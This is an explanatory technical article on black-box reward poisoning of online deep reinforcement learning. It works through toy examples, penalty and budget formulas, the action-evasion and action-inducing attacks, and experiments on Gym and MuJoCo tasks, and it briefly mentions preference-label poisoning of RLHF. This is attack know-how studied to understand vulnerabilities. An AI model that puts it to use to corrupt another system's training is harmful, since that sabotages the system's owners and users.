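# Black-box reward poisoning of online deep reinforcement learning

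## How an agent learns from rewards and what the attacker may change

Reward poisoning is an attack on an agent, a program that learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. An attacker who can alter the rewards during training can change what the agent learns without changing its code or the world it acts in. An untargeted attack aims only to make the agent perform poorly, while a targeted attack aims to make it behave in a particular way that the attacker chose in advance, called the target policy.

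This kind of learning is called reinforcement learning. It is "deep" when a neural network chooses or evaluates the actions, and "online" when the agent learns from experience it gathers during training. Many earlier poisoning attacks assumed a problem small enough to list every situation and action, and many assumed an attacker who knew the environment or the learning algorithm. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) dropped both assumptions while still limiting how much the attacker could change. In *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2025) did the same for targeted attacks. In *When Can You Poison Rewards*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked for which environments and targets no attack can succeed with only a little change to the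 rewards.

### States, actions and values

The usual model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a transition function $\mathcal{P}$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $\mathcal{R}$, and a distribution $\mu$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training runs in episodes, each of which starts in a state drawn from $\mu$ and continues until an ending condition is met.

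*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The remaining numbers are invented. Suppose that a search brings two cans on average and waiting brings one, that a search begun on a high battery leaves it low half the time, and that a search begun on a low battery ends in a rescue, with no cans, half the time. An episode lasts two steps and starts with a high battery.

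A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when the battery is high, wait when it is low." Its policy value is the total reward it earns on average in an episode. This policy has a value of 3.5, because the robot collects two cans from the first search, then two more by searching if the battery is still high or one by waiting if it is low. No other policy earns more here, so this one is optimal. The policy of always waiting has a value of 2.

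The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ now and following a given policy afterwards. Under the optimal policy, at the robot's first step, searching has a Q-value of 3.5 and waiting a Q-value of 3 (one can now, then two from a search). An agent with the right Q-values would only need to pick the largest. It has to estimate them from the rewards that arrive, and most methods lean on a relation that OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an introductory course, explains under the name of the Bellman equation. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the agent lands:

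$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

The star marks optimal behaviour, $s'$ is the next state, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less (it is 1 in the two-step example). A false reward distorts the estimate for the action it followed and then, through the equation's second term, the estimates for earlier actions that lead to the state where that action was taken.

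An agent learns what reward an action gives only by trying it. Learning algorithms therefore explore by sometimes taking an action other than the one they currently estimate to be best, either by choosing at random with a small probability or by adding noise to the chosen action. Exploring can mean giving up reward, so a good learner tries actions that seem poor less and less often. If searching has given the robot low rewards several times, it will rarely search, and it will be slow to discover that searching actually gives high rewards. Xu and colleagues say their attacks exploit this weakness, since an algorithm under attack may explore the environment too little and settle on an inferior policy.

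### The learners and the test tasks

The can-collecting robot could keep its Q-values in a table with five entries for each step of the episode. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. Five families of algorithm recur in the experiments, and each uses the reward a little differently.

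- Deep Q-networks (DQN) predict a Q-value for each of a finite list of actions, and training pulls each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted best prediction for the next state. The "dueling" variant estimates the worth of a state separately from the relative merit of each action, and the "double" variant uses one network to pick the next action and another to score it.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions. As OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* describes it, the algorithm fits a Q-function to reward plus discounted next value, then adjusts a second network, the policy, to output actions with a high Q-value.
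- Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) fits two Q-functions and learns from the lower estimate. In the version that OpenAI's *Twin Delayed DDPG* documents, it updates the policy once for every two updates of the Q-functions.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) maximises a trade-off between expected reward and entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* notes that more entropy means more exploration and can keep the policy from settling too early on a bad solution.
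- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses rewards to work out whether an action did better or worse than the policy's average in that state, a difference known as the advantage. It then makes the better actions more likely, in deliberately small steps.

In all five algorithms, the agent learns about its task only through the reward it receives. An attacker who changes this number does not need to know which algorithm the agent is running, at least in principle.

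The tasks come from two standard collections, Gym and MuJoCo. Gym is a library of test environments, and its control tasks are small physics problems with a short list of possible actions: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), rocking an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar) and swinging up a two-link arm (Acrobot). MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent moves a jointed body by setting continuous forces at the joints. Xu and colleagues use four bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer. Reward scales differ greatly between tasks. MountainCar gives −1 at every step and stops after at most 200 steps, so the worst possible score is −200, and good policies reach about −100. HalfCheetah runs for 1,000 steps, and the best policies collect around 12,000.

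### One attacked step

With an attacker present, a single training step $t$ goes as follows.

1. The agent is in state $s^t$ and takes action $a^t$.
2. The environment returns the true reward $r^t$ and moves to the next state $s^{t+1}$.
3. The attacker, who sees the state, the action and the reward, adds a perturbation $\Delta^t$. It may be zero.
4. The agent receives $r^t + \Delta^t$ together with the true next state, and learns from that.

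The agent receives only the sum of the true reward and the attacker's change, and cannot separate the two. Suppose the robot searches and brings back two cans. The true reward is 2, the attacker adds −2, and the agent records 0. If the attacker adds −2 after every search, the optimal Q-values at the first step under the false rewards are 1 for searching and 2 for waiting, so an agent that learns well will learn to wait. The true value of its policy then drops from 3.5 to 2.

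The attacker changes the rewards the agent receives but not the cans themselves, so an attack can still be scored using the true rewards. Xu and colleagues take the best policy the agent learned at any point during training and measure its value under the true rewards. The attacker wants that value to be as low as possible. A targeted attack is scored by how closely the agent's actions match those of the target policy, regardless of the reward they earn.

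Reward poisoning is one of several ways to interfere with such an agent. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what they disturb: the states (which covers both the agent's observations and the environment itself), the actions, the rewards or the model. Most published attacks target states, and comparatively few alter rewards or actions. An attack on observations changes what the agent sees but leaves the real state and reward as they were. It usually works because small changes in a neural network's input can cause large changes in its output. Action poisoning swaps the agent's action for another before it takes effect, so the agent credits the result to an action that was never carried out. Other attacks change the environment's dynamics, meaning the transitions between states. Attacks on a finished policy leave training alone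 and look for inputs that make the trained agent misbehave. Reward poisoning instead interferes with training, and the damage stays in the policy even if the attacker is gone by the time anyone uses the agent.

Some systems learn from human comparisons of two outputs. An attacker of such a system would falsify the preference labels rather than change rewards directly, as in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026).

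### What a black-box attacker knows

Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which states and actions are possible, and that it sees the current state, action and reward at each step. It does not know the learning algorithm, the network's parameters, the transition function or the reward function.

The attacker also lacks the memory and computing power to store the training history and learn from it. It therefore cannot get around the other limits by watching for a while, building a model of the environment and planning the attack with that model. Instead, it must use a rule, fixed before training starts, that turns the current state, action and reward into a perturbation. The reasons for these limits are practical. Companies often keep their algorithms private, the dynamics may be unknown even to the agent's owner, and some earlier attacks needed at least as much computation as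 the learner they attacked.

Other papers use "black-box" for attackers who can do a good deal more. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the attacker also starts without knowledge of the environment or the learner, but it faces a sequence of agents and can learn from the earlier ones. The black-box attacker of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues estimates what it needs from the recorded history, and the guarantee for its attack assumes a particular type of learner. A white-box attacker knows the environment, the learner or both from the start. Results for one of these attackers may not hold for another.

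### Four budgets

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the reward function, so the interesting attacks are those that change the rewards only a little. The literature measures the amount of change in four ways. Suppose the can-collecting robot trains for 10,000 steps and the attacker subtracts 2 from the reward at 300 of them, including both steps of some episodes.

| Budget | In symbols | In the example |
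|---|---|---|
| Per-step bound: the largest change to any single reward | $B = \max_t \lvert\Delta^t\rvert$ | 2 |
| Step budget: how many steps have a changed reward | $C = \sum_t \mathbb{1}[\Delta^t \neq 0]$, often given as the share $C/T$ | 300, or 3% |
| Total budget: the sum of all changes, ignoring sign | $C = \sum_t \lvert\Delta^t\rvert$ | 600 |
| Per-episode bound: the largest total change within one episode | $E = \max_e \sum_{t \in e} \lvert\Delta^t\rvert$ | 4 |

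The papers use $C$ for two different quantities. In the untargeted paper by Xu and colleagues, it is the number of steps at which the attacker alters the reward. In the targeted paper by Xu and Singh, and in the paper by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, it is the sum of the sizes of the changes. A $C$ of 600 means 600 altered rewards under the first definition, but under the second it could mean 300 rewards altered by 2 each or a single reward altered by 600. $T$ is the number of training steps in the first two papers and the number of episodes in the third.

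The total budget can never exceed the step budget times $B$, but an attack can be low on one measure and high on another. Changing every reward slightly keeps $B$ small but uses the whole step budget. Making a few very large changes uses little of the step budget but requires a large $B$, and the changes would stand out to anyone who looked at the rewards. Which attack is stealthier depends on what the defender checks. Xu and colleagues omit the per-episode bound from their theory to simplify the analysis, but impose it in their experiments. There, the attacker must let the true reward through whenever changing it would exceed the step or per-episode budget.

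The size of $B$ has to be judged against the task's reward scale. Xu and colleagues divide the gap between the best and worst episode totals by the maximum episode length, and set $B$ above the result because smaller changes may have no effect whatever the attack. This threshold is 0.5 for MountainCar and 12 for HalfCheetah. To calculate it, they needed to know how well the best policies score, which they estimated for MountainCar by training an agent without any attack. A strictly black-box attacker wouldn't know this, but could probably guess the order of magnitude from the rewards it observes, so the attacker in the experiments has only slightly more information than the definition allows.

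### The distance between two actions

The attacks in this literature compare the agent's action with some reference action and decide on that basis whether to change the reward. With a short list of actions the comparison is trivial: they match or they do not. With continuous forces two actions almost never match exactly, so the attacker needs a notion of "close". Xu and colleagues define a distance $d(a_1,a_2)$ that always lies between 0 and 1. For discrete actions it is 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions it is

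$$d(a_1,a_2) = \frac{\lVert a_1 - a_2 \rVert_2}{L},$$

the ordinary straight-line distance divided by $L$, the largest distance between any two possible actions. HalfCheetah has six motors, each with a setting from −1 to 1, which makes $L$ about 4.9. Two actions that agree on five motors and are at opposite extremes on the sixth are 2/4.9, or roughly 0.41, apart. Averaged over training, the same distance measures how far the agent's behaviour is from a given policy.

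### Where an attacker could get at the rewards

In the textbook account, the reward always comes from outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent therefore depends on whoever or whatever supplies the reward. Xu and colleagues point to robot control and recommendation systems that take their rewards from human feedback, where a user could deliberately give malicious ratings. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also mention recommenders that adapt to user preferences, and add the case of an agent trained on an untrusted simulator whose reward channel someone has tampered with.

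These settings motivate the research but are not recorded incidents. The experiments in both papers use simulated control tasks, with the researchers playing the attacker. Some of the settings fit the threat model better than others. Someone who controls a simulator can read every state and action and change any reward. They would probably know the dynamics too, so the black-box limits seem to understate what this attacker could do. A user who rates recommendations fits the model poorly, because they can't see other users' interactions and can only give ratings that the scale allows.

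## Making an agent perform badly by penalising chosen actions

An attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the environment cannot predict what a single false reward will do to the agent. Xu and colleagues get round this by keeping the attack constant. If the attacker changes the reward for a given action in a given state in the same way every time, the agent in effect trains in a different environment, with the true states, actions and transitions but a fixed false reward function $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$. They call this an adversarial MDP; "poisoned environment" is a plainer name. At step $t$ the attacker adds

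$$\Delta^t = \hat r^t - r^t, \qquad \hat r^t \sim \widehat{\mathcal{R}}(s^t, a^t),$$

so the agent receives $\hat r^t$ in place of the true reward. The attacker does not have to know the true reward function to do this. A rule such as "subtract 2 whenever the agent turns left" settles every false reward, even though the attacker could not list them in advance.

Keeping the rule constant makes the poisoned environment fixed, and learning algorithms are designed to find a good policy in any fixed environment. The attacker can therefore expect the agent to end up near the best policy of the poisoned environment, whichever algorithm the agent runs. An attack that adjusted to the agent's progress might need fewer changes, but predicting its effect would require knowledge of the algorithm.

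A small invented example illustrates most of the theory. An episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent chooses between two actions, R and L. R gives a reward of 1 and L gives 0.2, and neither affects what happens later, so always taking R returns 10 and always taking L returns 2. Suppose an attacker subtracts 2 from the reward every time the agent takes R. The agent then receives −1 for R and still receives 0.2 for L, so the best policy in the poisoned environment is to take L every time. An agent that learns well will do that, and its true return will fall from 10 to 2.

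### The efficient-learner assumption

How well must the agent learn for this to work? Xu and colleagues assume that for any efficient algorithm there are three small numbers, $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and $p$, with the following property. After $T$ steps of training in any fixed environment, with probability at least $1-p$,

$$V^{\pi_0} \ge V^{\pi^*} - \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a^t, \pi^*(s^t)\big) \le \delta.$$

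Here $\pi_0$ is the best policy the agent has learned, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy of the environment it trains in, and $d$ is the distance between actions. $\epsilon$ is how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one in value, $\delta$ is the average distance between the agent's actions and the optimal ones, and $p$ is the chance that a training run goes wrong. The formal statement requires all three to be much smaller than 1. This is odd for $\epsilon$ in a task like HalfCheetah, where returns reach 12,000, so it makes more sense to read the condition as requiring $\epsilon$ to be small relative to the returns.

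The shortfall $\epsilon$ affects what the agent learns, while $\delta$ affects how much poisoning the attack needs. With a small set of actions, $\delta$ is the share of training steps at which the agent takes an action other than the optimal one. This share covers all of training, including the early steps when the agent still performs poorly. If an agent chooses between R and L by coin toss for the first tenth of training, those steps alone add 0.05 to $\delta$.

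The argument for the assumption is that common exploration methods mostly take the action that currently looks best and only occasionally deviate from it. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* relies on a similar assumption, that the number of clearly suboptimal actions grows more slowly than the number of training steps. Several algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions provably satisfy this. Their share of clearly suboptimal actions shrinks towards zero as training goes on, whereas $\delta$ is a fixed share. Deep learning algorithms have no such proof, so Xu and colleagues have to assume the behaviour. In the first version of their paper, they also assumed that the agent always finds the exact optimum.

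The weakest part of the assumption is that it covers *any* fixed environment, because for any given number of training steps, some environment is too hard to learn. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a delayed-reward problem of size $N$ in which the expected learning time grows as $2^N$ unless the agent explores with later steps in mind, which most reinforcement learning agents do not do.

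In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their paper on targeted attacks, Xu and Singh (2023) make a weaker claim. They assume efficient learning only for a set of learnable environments, and that the environments their attack creates belong to this set. They justify the second assumption on the grounds that the penalty arrives immediately after the action, so the agent does not have to trace a bad outcome back through many steps. This is a plausible reason to expect the agent to learn to avoid the penalties, but the agent must also find the best of the policies that avoid them, which may be as hard as the original task.

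Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, points out that a deep learner must compress its experience into a neural network, and that training often ends in mediocre performance or collapse. Algorithms such as SAC, which deliberately keep the policy random, may also have a $\delta$ that is not small. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* reports that such algorithms can fail at control tasks that need precise actions, where other algorithms succeed.

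A learner that breaks the assumption may still be vulnerable to the attack. If $\delta$ is large, the agent keeps taking penalised actions, so the attacker has to corrupt more steps. If $\epsilon$ is large, the agent learns a policy other than the best one for the poisoned environment, and that policy could be better or worse under the true rewards.

### Why corrupting random steps usually fails

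The simplest attack in the framework ignores what the agent does. In the uniform random attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount $\Delta$ at each step with probability $\kappa$, whatever the state and action (a negative $\Delta$ means a bonus). The step budget is about $\kappa T$. If $L^\pi$ is the average length of an episode under policy $\pi$, the value of that policy in the poisoned environment is

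$$\widehat V^{\pi} = V^{\pi} - \kappa \Delta L^{\pi}.$$

The attack can change which policy is best only through differences in episode length. When all episodes are equally long, every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In the ten-step example, subtracting 2 at a random 5 per cent of steps lowers the average reward for R from 1 to 0.9 and for L from 0.2 to 0.1. Always taking R now returns 9 and always taking L returns 1. An agent that learns well still takes R, and its true return is still 10.

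The attack also fails when the changed rewards favour good policies. In MountainCar, the agent loses 1 for each step, so better policies have shorter episodes, and a random penalty gives the agent more reason to finish quickly. In CartPole, the agent receives 1 for each step it keeps the pole up, so a random bonus gives it more reason to do so. Xu and colleagues call an attack trivial if the agent can still learn as good a policy as it would without the attack, and they prove that the uniform random attack is trivial in all these cases.

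Changing rewards at random steps can work if the changes have the right sign, but they must be very large. If the attacker in MountainCar adds a bonus $b$ at a random fraction $\kappa$ of steps, each step is worth $-1+\kappa b$ on average, so the agent gains from prolonging the episode only if $b$ exceeds $1/\kappa$. At 5 per cent of steps, the bonus must be more than 20, but the attacker in the experiments may change a MountainCar reward by at most 2.5.

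The theory needs qualifying for learners that estimate Q-values with a neural network. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding the same constant to every reward changes how the agent learns, even though the optimal policy stays the same. A network's predictions usually start near zero. If a positive constant raises all the rewards, untried actions look worse than those the agent has tried, so it keeps choosing the familiar ones. A negative constant makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more. In a maze with a single reward at the far corner, a negative shift sped up learning considerably. A random bonus could therefore harm a deep Q-learner even where it is trivial under the theory, and a random penalty could help one. The proof doesn't account for this because it assumes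 that the agent learns equally well in both environments.

Random corruption spreads the attacker's budget across all actions, even where episode lengths differ. An attacker who can subtract 2 from the reward at 5 per cent of steps, chosen at random, lowers the average reward of each action by only 0.1. They would have to corrupt every step to lower it by the full 2.

### Spending the budget where the agent seldom goes

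Subtracting 2 from the reward each time the agent takes action R lowers R's average reward by the full 2, however rarely the agent takes it. Once the agent has learned to prefer action L, it rarely takes R. If it still explores R on 5 per cent of steps, the attacker corrupts only those steps, which over 10,000 steps of training means 500 altered rewards and a total change of 1,000. Corrupting the same number of random steps achieved nothing.

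Xu and colleagues derive two principles from this.

1. The policies that are within $\epsilon$ of the best in the poisoned environment must have a low value in the true one. Otherwise the agent learns something good in spite of the attack.
2. At the actions of the poisoned environment's best policy, and at actions close to them, the false and true rewards must be the same. The agent takes these actions at most steps, and each change there would cost the attacker part of the budget.

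An attack can easily satisfy one principle and break the other. Reversing the sign of every reward turns the worst policy into the best one, which satisfies the first principle perfectly. In the example, R becomes −1 and L becomes −0.2, so the agent learns L and its true return drops to 2, as before. But the attacker must now alter the reward for L as well, which means corrupting every step throughout training. Rewarding bad actions has the same defect, because the attacker has to give the bonus more often as the agent learns to take those actions. Bonuses can also fail outright. Xu and colleagues show this for CartPole, where a policy that balances the pole for longer can collect bonuses on more steps, so larger bonuses need not help.

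### Action evasion and action inducing

Both attacks that Xu and colleagues propose only subtract from the reward. Before training, the attacker draws a policy $\pi^\dagger$ at random and uses it to decide which actions to penalise. The other parameters are the size of the penalty, $\Delta > 0$, and a radius $\rho$ between 0 and 1 within which two continuous actions count as close.

- **Action evasion** penalises the agent for acting like $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker subtracts $\Delta$ whenever $d(a^t, \pi^\dagger(s^t)) < \rho$.
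- **Action inducing** penalises the agent for acting differently from $\pi^\dagger$. The attacker subtracts $\Delta$ whenever $d(a^t, \pi^\dagger(s^t)) \ge \rho$.

The paper shortens the second name to "AI attack", where "AI" does not mean artificial intelligence. The attack's formal definition gives $\Delta$ the wrong sign, which would turn the penalty into a bonus, but the proof uses a positive penalty. Either attack needs only enough memory to store $\pi^\dagger$ and enough computation to look up one action per step. The radius makes no difference when there is only a short list of actions.

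Action evasion takes away one action in each state and leaves the agent free to choose among the rest. Whether this does much damage depends on the task. Xu and colleagues explain this with a maze in which some crossroads have only one direction that leads to the exit. The attacker blocks a random direction at every location, and the agent never gets out if the correct direction is blocked at even one of these crossroads. With four directions and independent choices, the chance of this happening in a maze with $n$ such crossroads is $1-(3/4)^n$, which is 76 per cent for five crossroads and 94 per cent for ten.

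Without walls, the same attack is nearly harmless, because the agent can avoid the penalised direction at every location and still reach the exit by a slightly longer path. Action inducing is meant for this case. The agent learns to follow the random policy's direction at every location, and these directions are unlikely to lead it to the exit.

Action inducing generally does more damage than action evasion, but it usually requires the attacker to corrupt more steps. Suppose each of the ten steps offers four actions, one with a reward of 1 and three with a reward of 0.2, and the attacker draws a separate random action for each step of the episode. Action evasion penalises the good action at a quarter of the steps on average, so an agent that avoids penalised actions gets a true return of 8. Action inducing penalises the good action at three quarters of the steps on average, which reduces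 the return to 4. If the agent instead chooses uniformly at random at 5 per cent of steps, the attacker penalises one in four of these choices under action evasion and three in four under action inducing, or 1.25 and 3.75 per cent of all steps respectively.

The maze argument treats the choice at each location as independent, which real attacks only approximate. In the experiments, $\pi^\dagger$ is an untrained network that the attacker gets from a freshly initialised learning algorithm. An untrained network tends to give similar outputs for similar states, so it might choose much the same direction across a large part of the maze. How badly the agent performs would then depend a good deal on the random initialisation.

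### How large the penalty must be and what it achieves

One formula covers both attacks. Let $N^\pi$ be the average number of steps per episode at which policy $\pi$ takes a penalised action. Its value in the poisoned environment is then

$$\widehat V^{\pi} = V^{\pi} - \Delta N^{\pi}.$$

Call a policy clean if $N^\pi = 0$, and let $\hat\pi^*$ be the clean policy with the highest value. A clean policy has the same value in both environments. The penalty is large enough if every other policy ends up more than $\epsilon$ below the best clean one:

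$$V^{\hat\pi^*} - \epsilon \;>\; \max_{\pi:\,N^\pi > 0} \big(V^{\pi} - \Delta N^{\pi}\big).$$

When this holds, an efficient learner learns a clean policy with probability at least $1-p$. For a short list of actions, Xu and colleagues obtain the bounds

$$V \le (1-p)\,V^{\hat\pi^*} + p\,V^*, \qquad B = \Delta, \qquad C \le (1-p)\,\delta T + pT,$$

where $V$ is the expected true value of the learned policy, $V^*$ is the best value possible in the true environment, and $C$ is the expected number of corrupted steps. The bound on $C$ follows from counting. If training goes as assumed, the agent departs from $\hat\pi^*$ at no more than $\delta T$ steps, and the attacker can only have corrupted those. If training goes wrong, the attacker may have to corrupt all $T$.

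In the original two-action example, taking R once instead of L gains 0.8 and incurs the penalty, so the condition is $\Delta > 0.8 + \epsilon$. A penalty of 2 meets this condition as long as the agent's shortfall $\epsilon$ is below 1.2. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, the upper bounds are 2.08 for the expected true value and 595 out of 10,000 for the number of corrupted steps.

The bound on $V$ applies to a policy that is near-optimal under the false rewards. The experiments instead measure the attack by the best policy the agent had at any point in training. This is a stricter test because the agent may have kept that policy only briefly.

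For continuous actions, $\delta$ in the bound on $C$ becomes $\delta/m$, where $m$ is the smallest distance, over all states, between the action of $\hat\pi^*$ and the edge of the penalised region. If the agent's actions are $\delta$ away from those of $\hat\pi^*$ on average, they can be $m$ or more away in at most a fraction $\delta/m$ of the steps, and only in those steps can they cross the edge. But $m$ will often be zero, because when the truly best action lies inside the penalised region, the agent usually does best by going as close to it as it can without a penalty, which puts $\hat\pi^*$ on the edge. A little exploration noise then repeatedly pushes the agent's actions into the region. The bound is infinite when $m = 0$, so for the MuJoCo bodies the claim of a small step budget rests on the experiments.

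In a continuous environment, where states can be arbitrarily rare, no finite penalty strictly satisfies the condition on the penalty. Suppose a policy copies $\hat\pi^*$ except in a state that comes up once in ten thousand episodes, where it takes a penalised action. Its $N^\pi$ is so small that a moderate penalty barely lowers its value, and it stays within $\epsilon$ of the best. For finite problems in which the attacker wants one particular policy, *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact penalty needed, and one of its terms is $\epsilon$ divided by how often the state comes up.

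An agent that learns a near-optimal policy in the poisoned environment may still take some penalised actions, but it gains almost nothing from them. Suppose that a penalty of $\Delta_0$ is just enough to make $\hat\pi^*$ optimal there, so that $V^\pi \le V^{\hat\pi^*} + \Delta_0 N^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$, and that the attacker uses $2\Delta_0$. Any policy whose poisoned value is within $\epsilon$ of the best then has $\Delta_0 N^\pi \le \epsilon$, so its true value is at most $\epsilon$ above that of $\hat\pi^*$.

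An attacker might also run out of budget before training ends, after which the agent receives true rewards again. Xu and Singh argue that the effect of their targeted attack lasts because the agent now seldom tries the actions it has learned to avoid. Suppose the attacker in the two-action example stops after 500 corrupted steps, and the agent values R at the unweighted average of every reward R has brought. After 500 false rewards of −1, it needs more than 750 true rewards of 1 to raise that average above 0.2. If it tries R at 5 per cent of steps, this takes about 15,000 steps, longer than the attack lasted. A deep network that gives more weight to recent experience would recover sooner.

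### When a delayed bonus makes the penalty too small

So far each use of R has brought its own small gain, so a penalty slightly above that gain was enough. In a modified version of the example, the agent also receives a bonus of 10 at the end of the episode if it has taken R at least $m$ times. The state must now include the running count of Rs, but nothing else changes. Always taking R now returns 20, and always taking L still returns 2.

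A policy that takes R exactly $m$ times earns $0.8m + 10$ more than one that always takes L, and it incurs $m$ penalties. To make L the better choice, the attacker needs

$$\Delta > \frac{0.8m + 10}{m} = 0.8 + \frac{10}{m}.$$

This is a special case of the general formula in the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper, which divides the difference in value between two policies by the difference in their numbers of penalised steps.

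| Rs needed for the bonus | True gain over always taking L | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

If the agent must take R ten times to earn the bonus, a penalty of 2 still works because the ten penalties together outweigh the bonus. The true return falls from 20 to 2. If a single R is enough, the agent accepts one penalty of 2 to collect the bonus of 10. It takes R once per episode and L nine times, for a true return of 12.8. The attacker also has to corrupt one step in ten for the rest of training, because the best policy in the poisoned environment includes a penalised action, which breaks the second principle.

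In the case with ten Rs, always taking L is the best plan from the start of the episode, but not from every later point. An agent that has explored R on the first two steps has already incurred those penalties, and does better to keep taking R. Eight more Rs will bring it 2 in total (eight times −1, plus the bonus), while eight Ls would bring 1.6. If the agent explores R on 5 per cent of steps, this happens in about one episode in 400 and adds little to the amount of poisoning. An agent that explored much more would reach this point often, learn how to earn the bonus, and take R on many more steps.

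Xu and colleagues set $B$ above a threshold equal to the range of episode totals divided by the number of steps, which is 18/10, or 1.8, in the example. This threshold is right when the bonus requires ten Rs, but too low whenever a good policy can get its extra reward with fewer penalised steps. In their experiments, they set $B$ at roughly three to seven times the threshold, depending on the task. The ratio they use for HalfCheetah, three and a half, would allow a penalty of 6.3 in the example, which is enough if the bonus takes two Rs but not if it takes only one.

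## Tests of the untargeted attacks on eight control and MuJoCo tasks

Xu and colleagues published their first experiments in May 2022 and added to them in a 2023 revision. They attacked agents on the four Gym tasks and four MuJoCo tasks introduced earlier. The agents learned the Gym tasks with a dueling deep Q-network or a dueling double deep Q-network, and the MuJoCo tasks with DDPG, TD3, SAC or PPO. In the 2022 version, the researchers chose the two algorithms that learned each task best without an attack. One trained the agent and the other supplied the network for the attacker's policy $\pi^\dagger$, so the attack could not benefit from any similarity between the two.

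Training lasted between 80,000 and 600,000 steps, long enough for an unattacked agent to converge. The researchers measured the agent's current policy under the true rewards at regular intervals and kept the highest value from each run, so a low score means the agent never learned a good policy. Each reported score is an average over ten runs.

All the attacks had the same hard limits, but they used up the step budget at different rates. The random attack spread its changes over all of training. Action evasion and action inducing change a reward whenever the agent takes a penalised action, so they can use up the budget early, after which the agent trains on true rewards. For the random attack, the researchers tried both penalties and bonuses and reported whichever did more harm.

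### How the budgets compare with normal rewards

The table lists the limits Xu and colleagues set for each task. The average reward range, which is the threshold described earlier, is the range of episode totals divided by the maximum episode length.

| Task | Training steps | Per-step bound $B$ | Average reward range per step | $B$ ÷ reward range | Per-episode bound $E$ | Range of episode totals |
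|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 80,000 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | 120,000 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 800 | 1,200 |
| MountainCar | 80,000 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 200 | 100 |
| Acrobot | 80,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 500 | 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 600,000 | 42 | 12 | 3.5 | 6,300 | 12,000 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 25 | 4 | 6.3 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Walker2d | 600,000 | 25 | 5 | 5.0 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
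| Swimmer | 600,000 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 6.7 | 80 | 120 |

These are large changes to single rewards. A good HalfCheetah policy earns about 12 per step, and a penalty of 42 turns that into −30. In Hopper, a reward of 4 becomes −21. CartPole gives 1 at every step and MountainCar gives −1, so a simple range check would catch a reward of −4 in the first or −3.5 in the second. The attacks alter only a small share of rewards, which the researchers mostly varied between 0.5 and 20 per cent of training steps, but anyone who looked at an altered reward would probably notice it.

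The researchers say they keep the per-episode bound $E$ below the range of episode totals, so that the changes in an episode never exceed what the agent could gain in it. But $E$ equals the range in CartPole, is 25% above it in Acrobot, and is twice the range in MountainCar.

This matters more than it may seem, because a per-episode bound limits how bad a policy an efficient learner can end up with. Penalties can take at most $E$ from an episode, so the truly optimal policy $\pi^*$ still returns at least $V^* - E$ under the false rewards. Whatever policy $\pi'$ does best under the false rewards must return at least as much there. Penalties only ever lower a return, so the true value of $\pi'$ is at least as high again:

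$$V^{\pi'} \;\ge\; \widehat V^{\pi'} \;\ge\; \widehat V^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; V^* - E.$$

For HalfCheetah this floor is 12,000 − 6,300, or 5,700. For MountainCar it is −300, which gives no protection because the worst possible score is −200. If $E$ had been below 100, as the rule requires, an efficient learner in MountainCar could not have ended up with the worst score.

Xu and colleagues also varied $E$ in MountainCar and Acrobot, with a dueling DQN as the learner. The damage hardly changed as long as $E$ was larger than the range of episode totals. This suggests that their results don't depend much on the exact value they chose, but it gives little evidence about the smaller values that the rule would allow.

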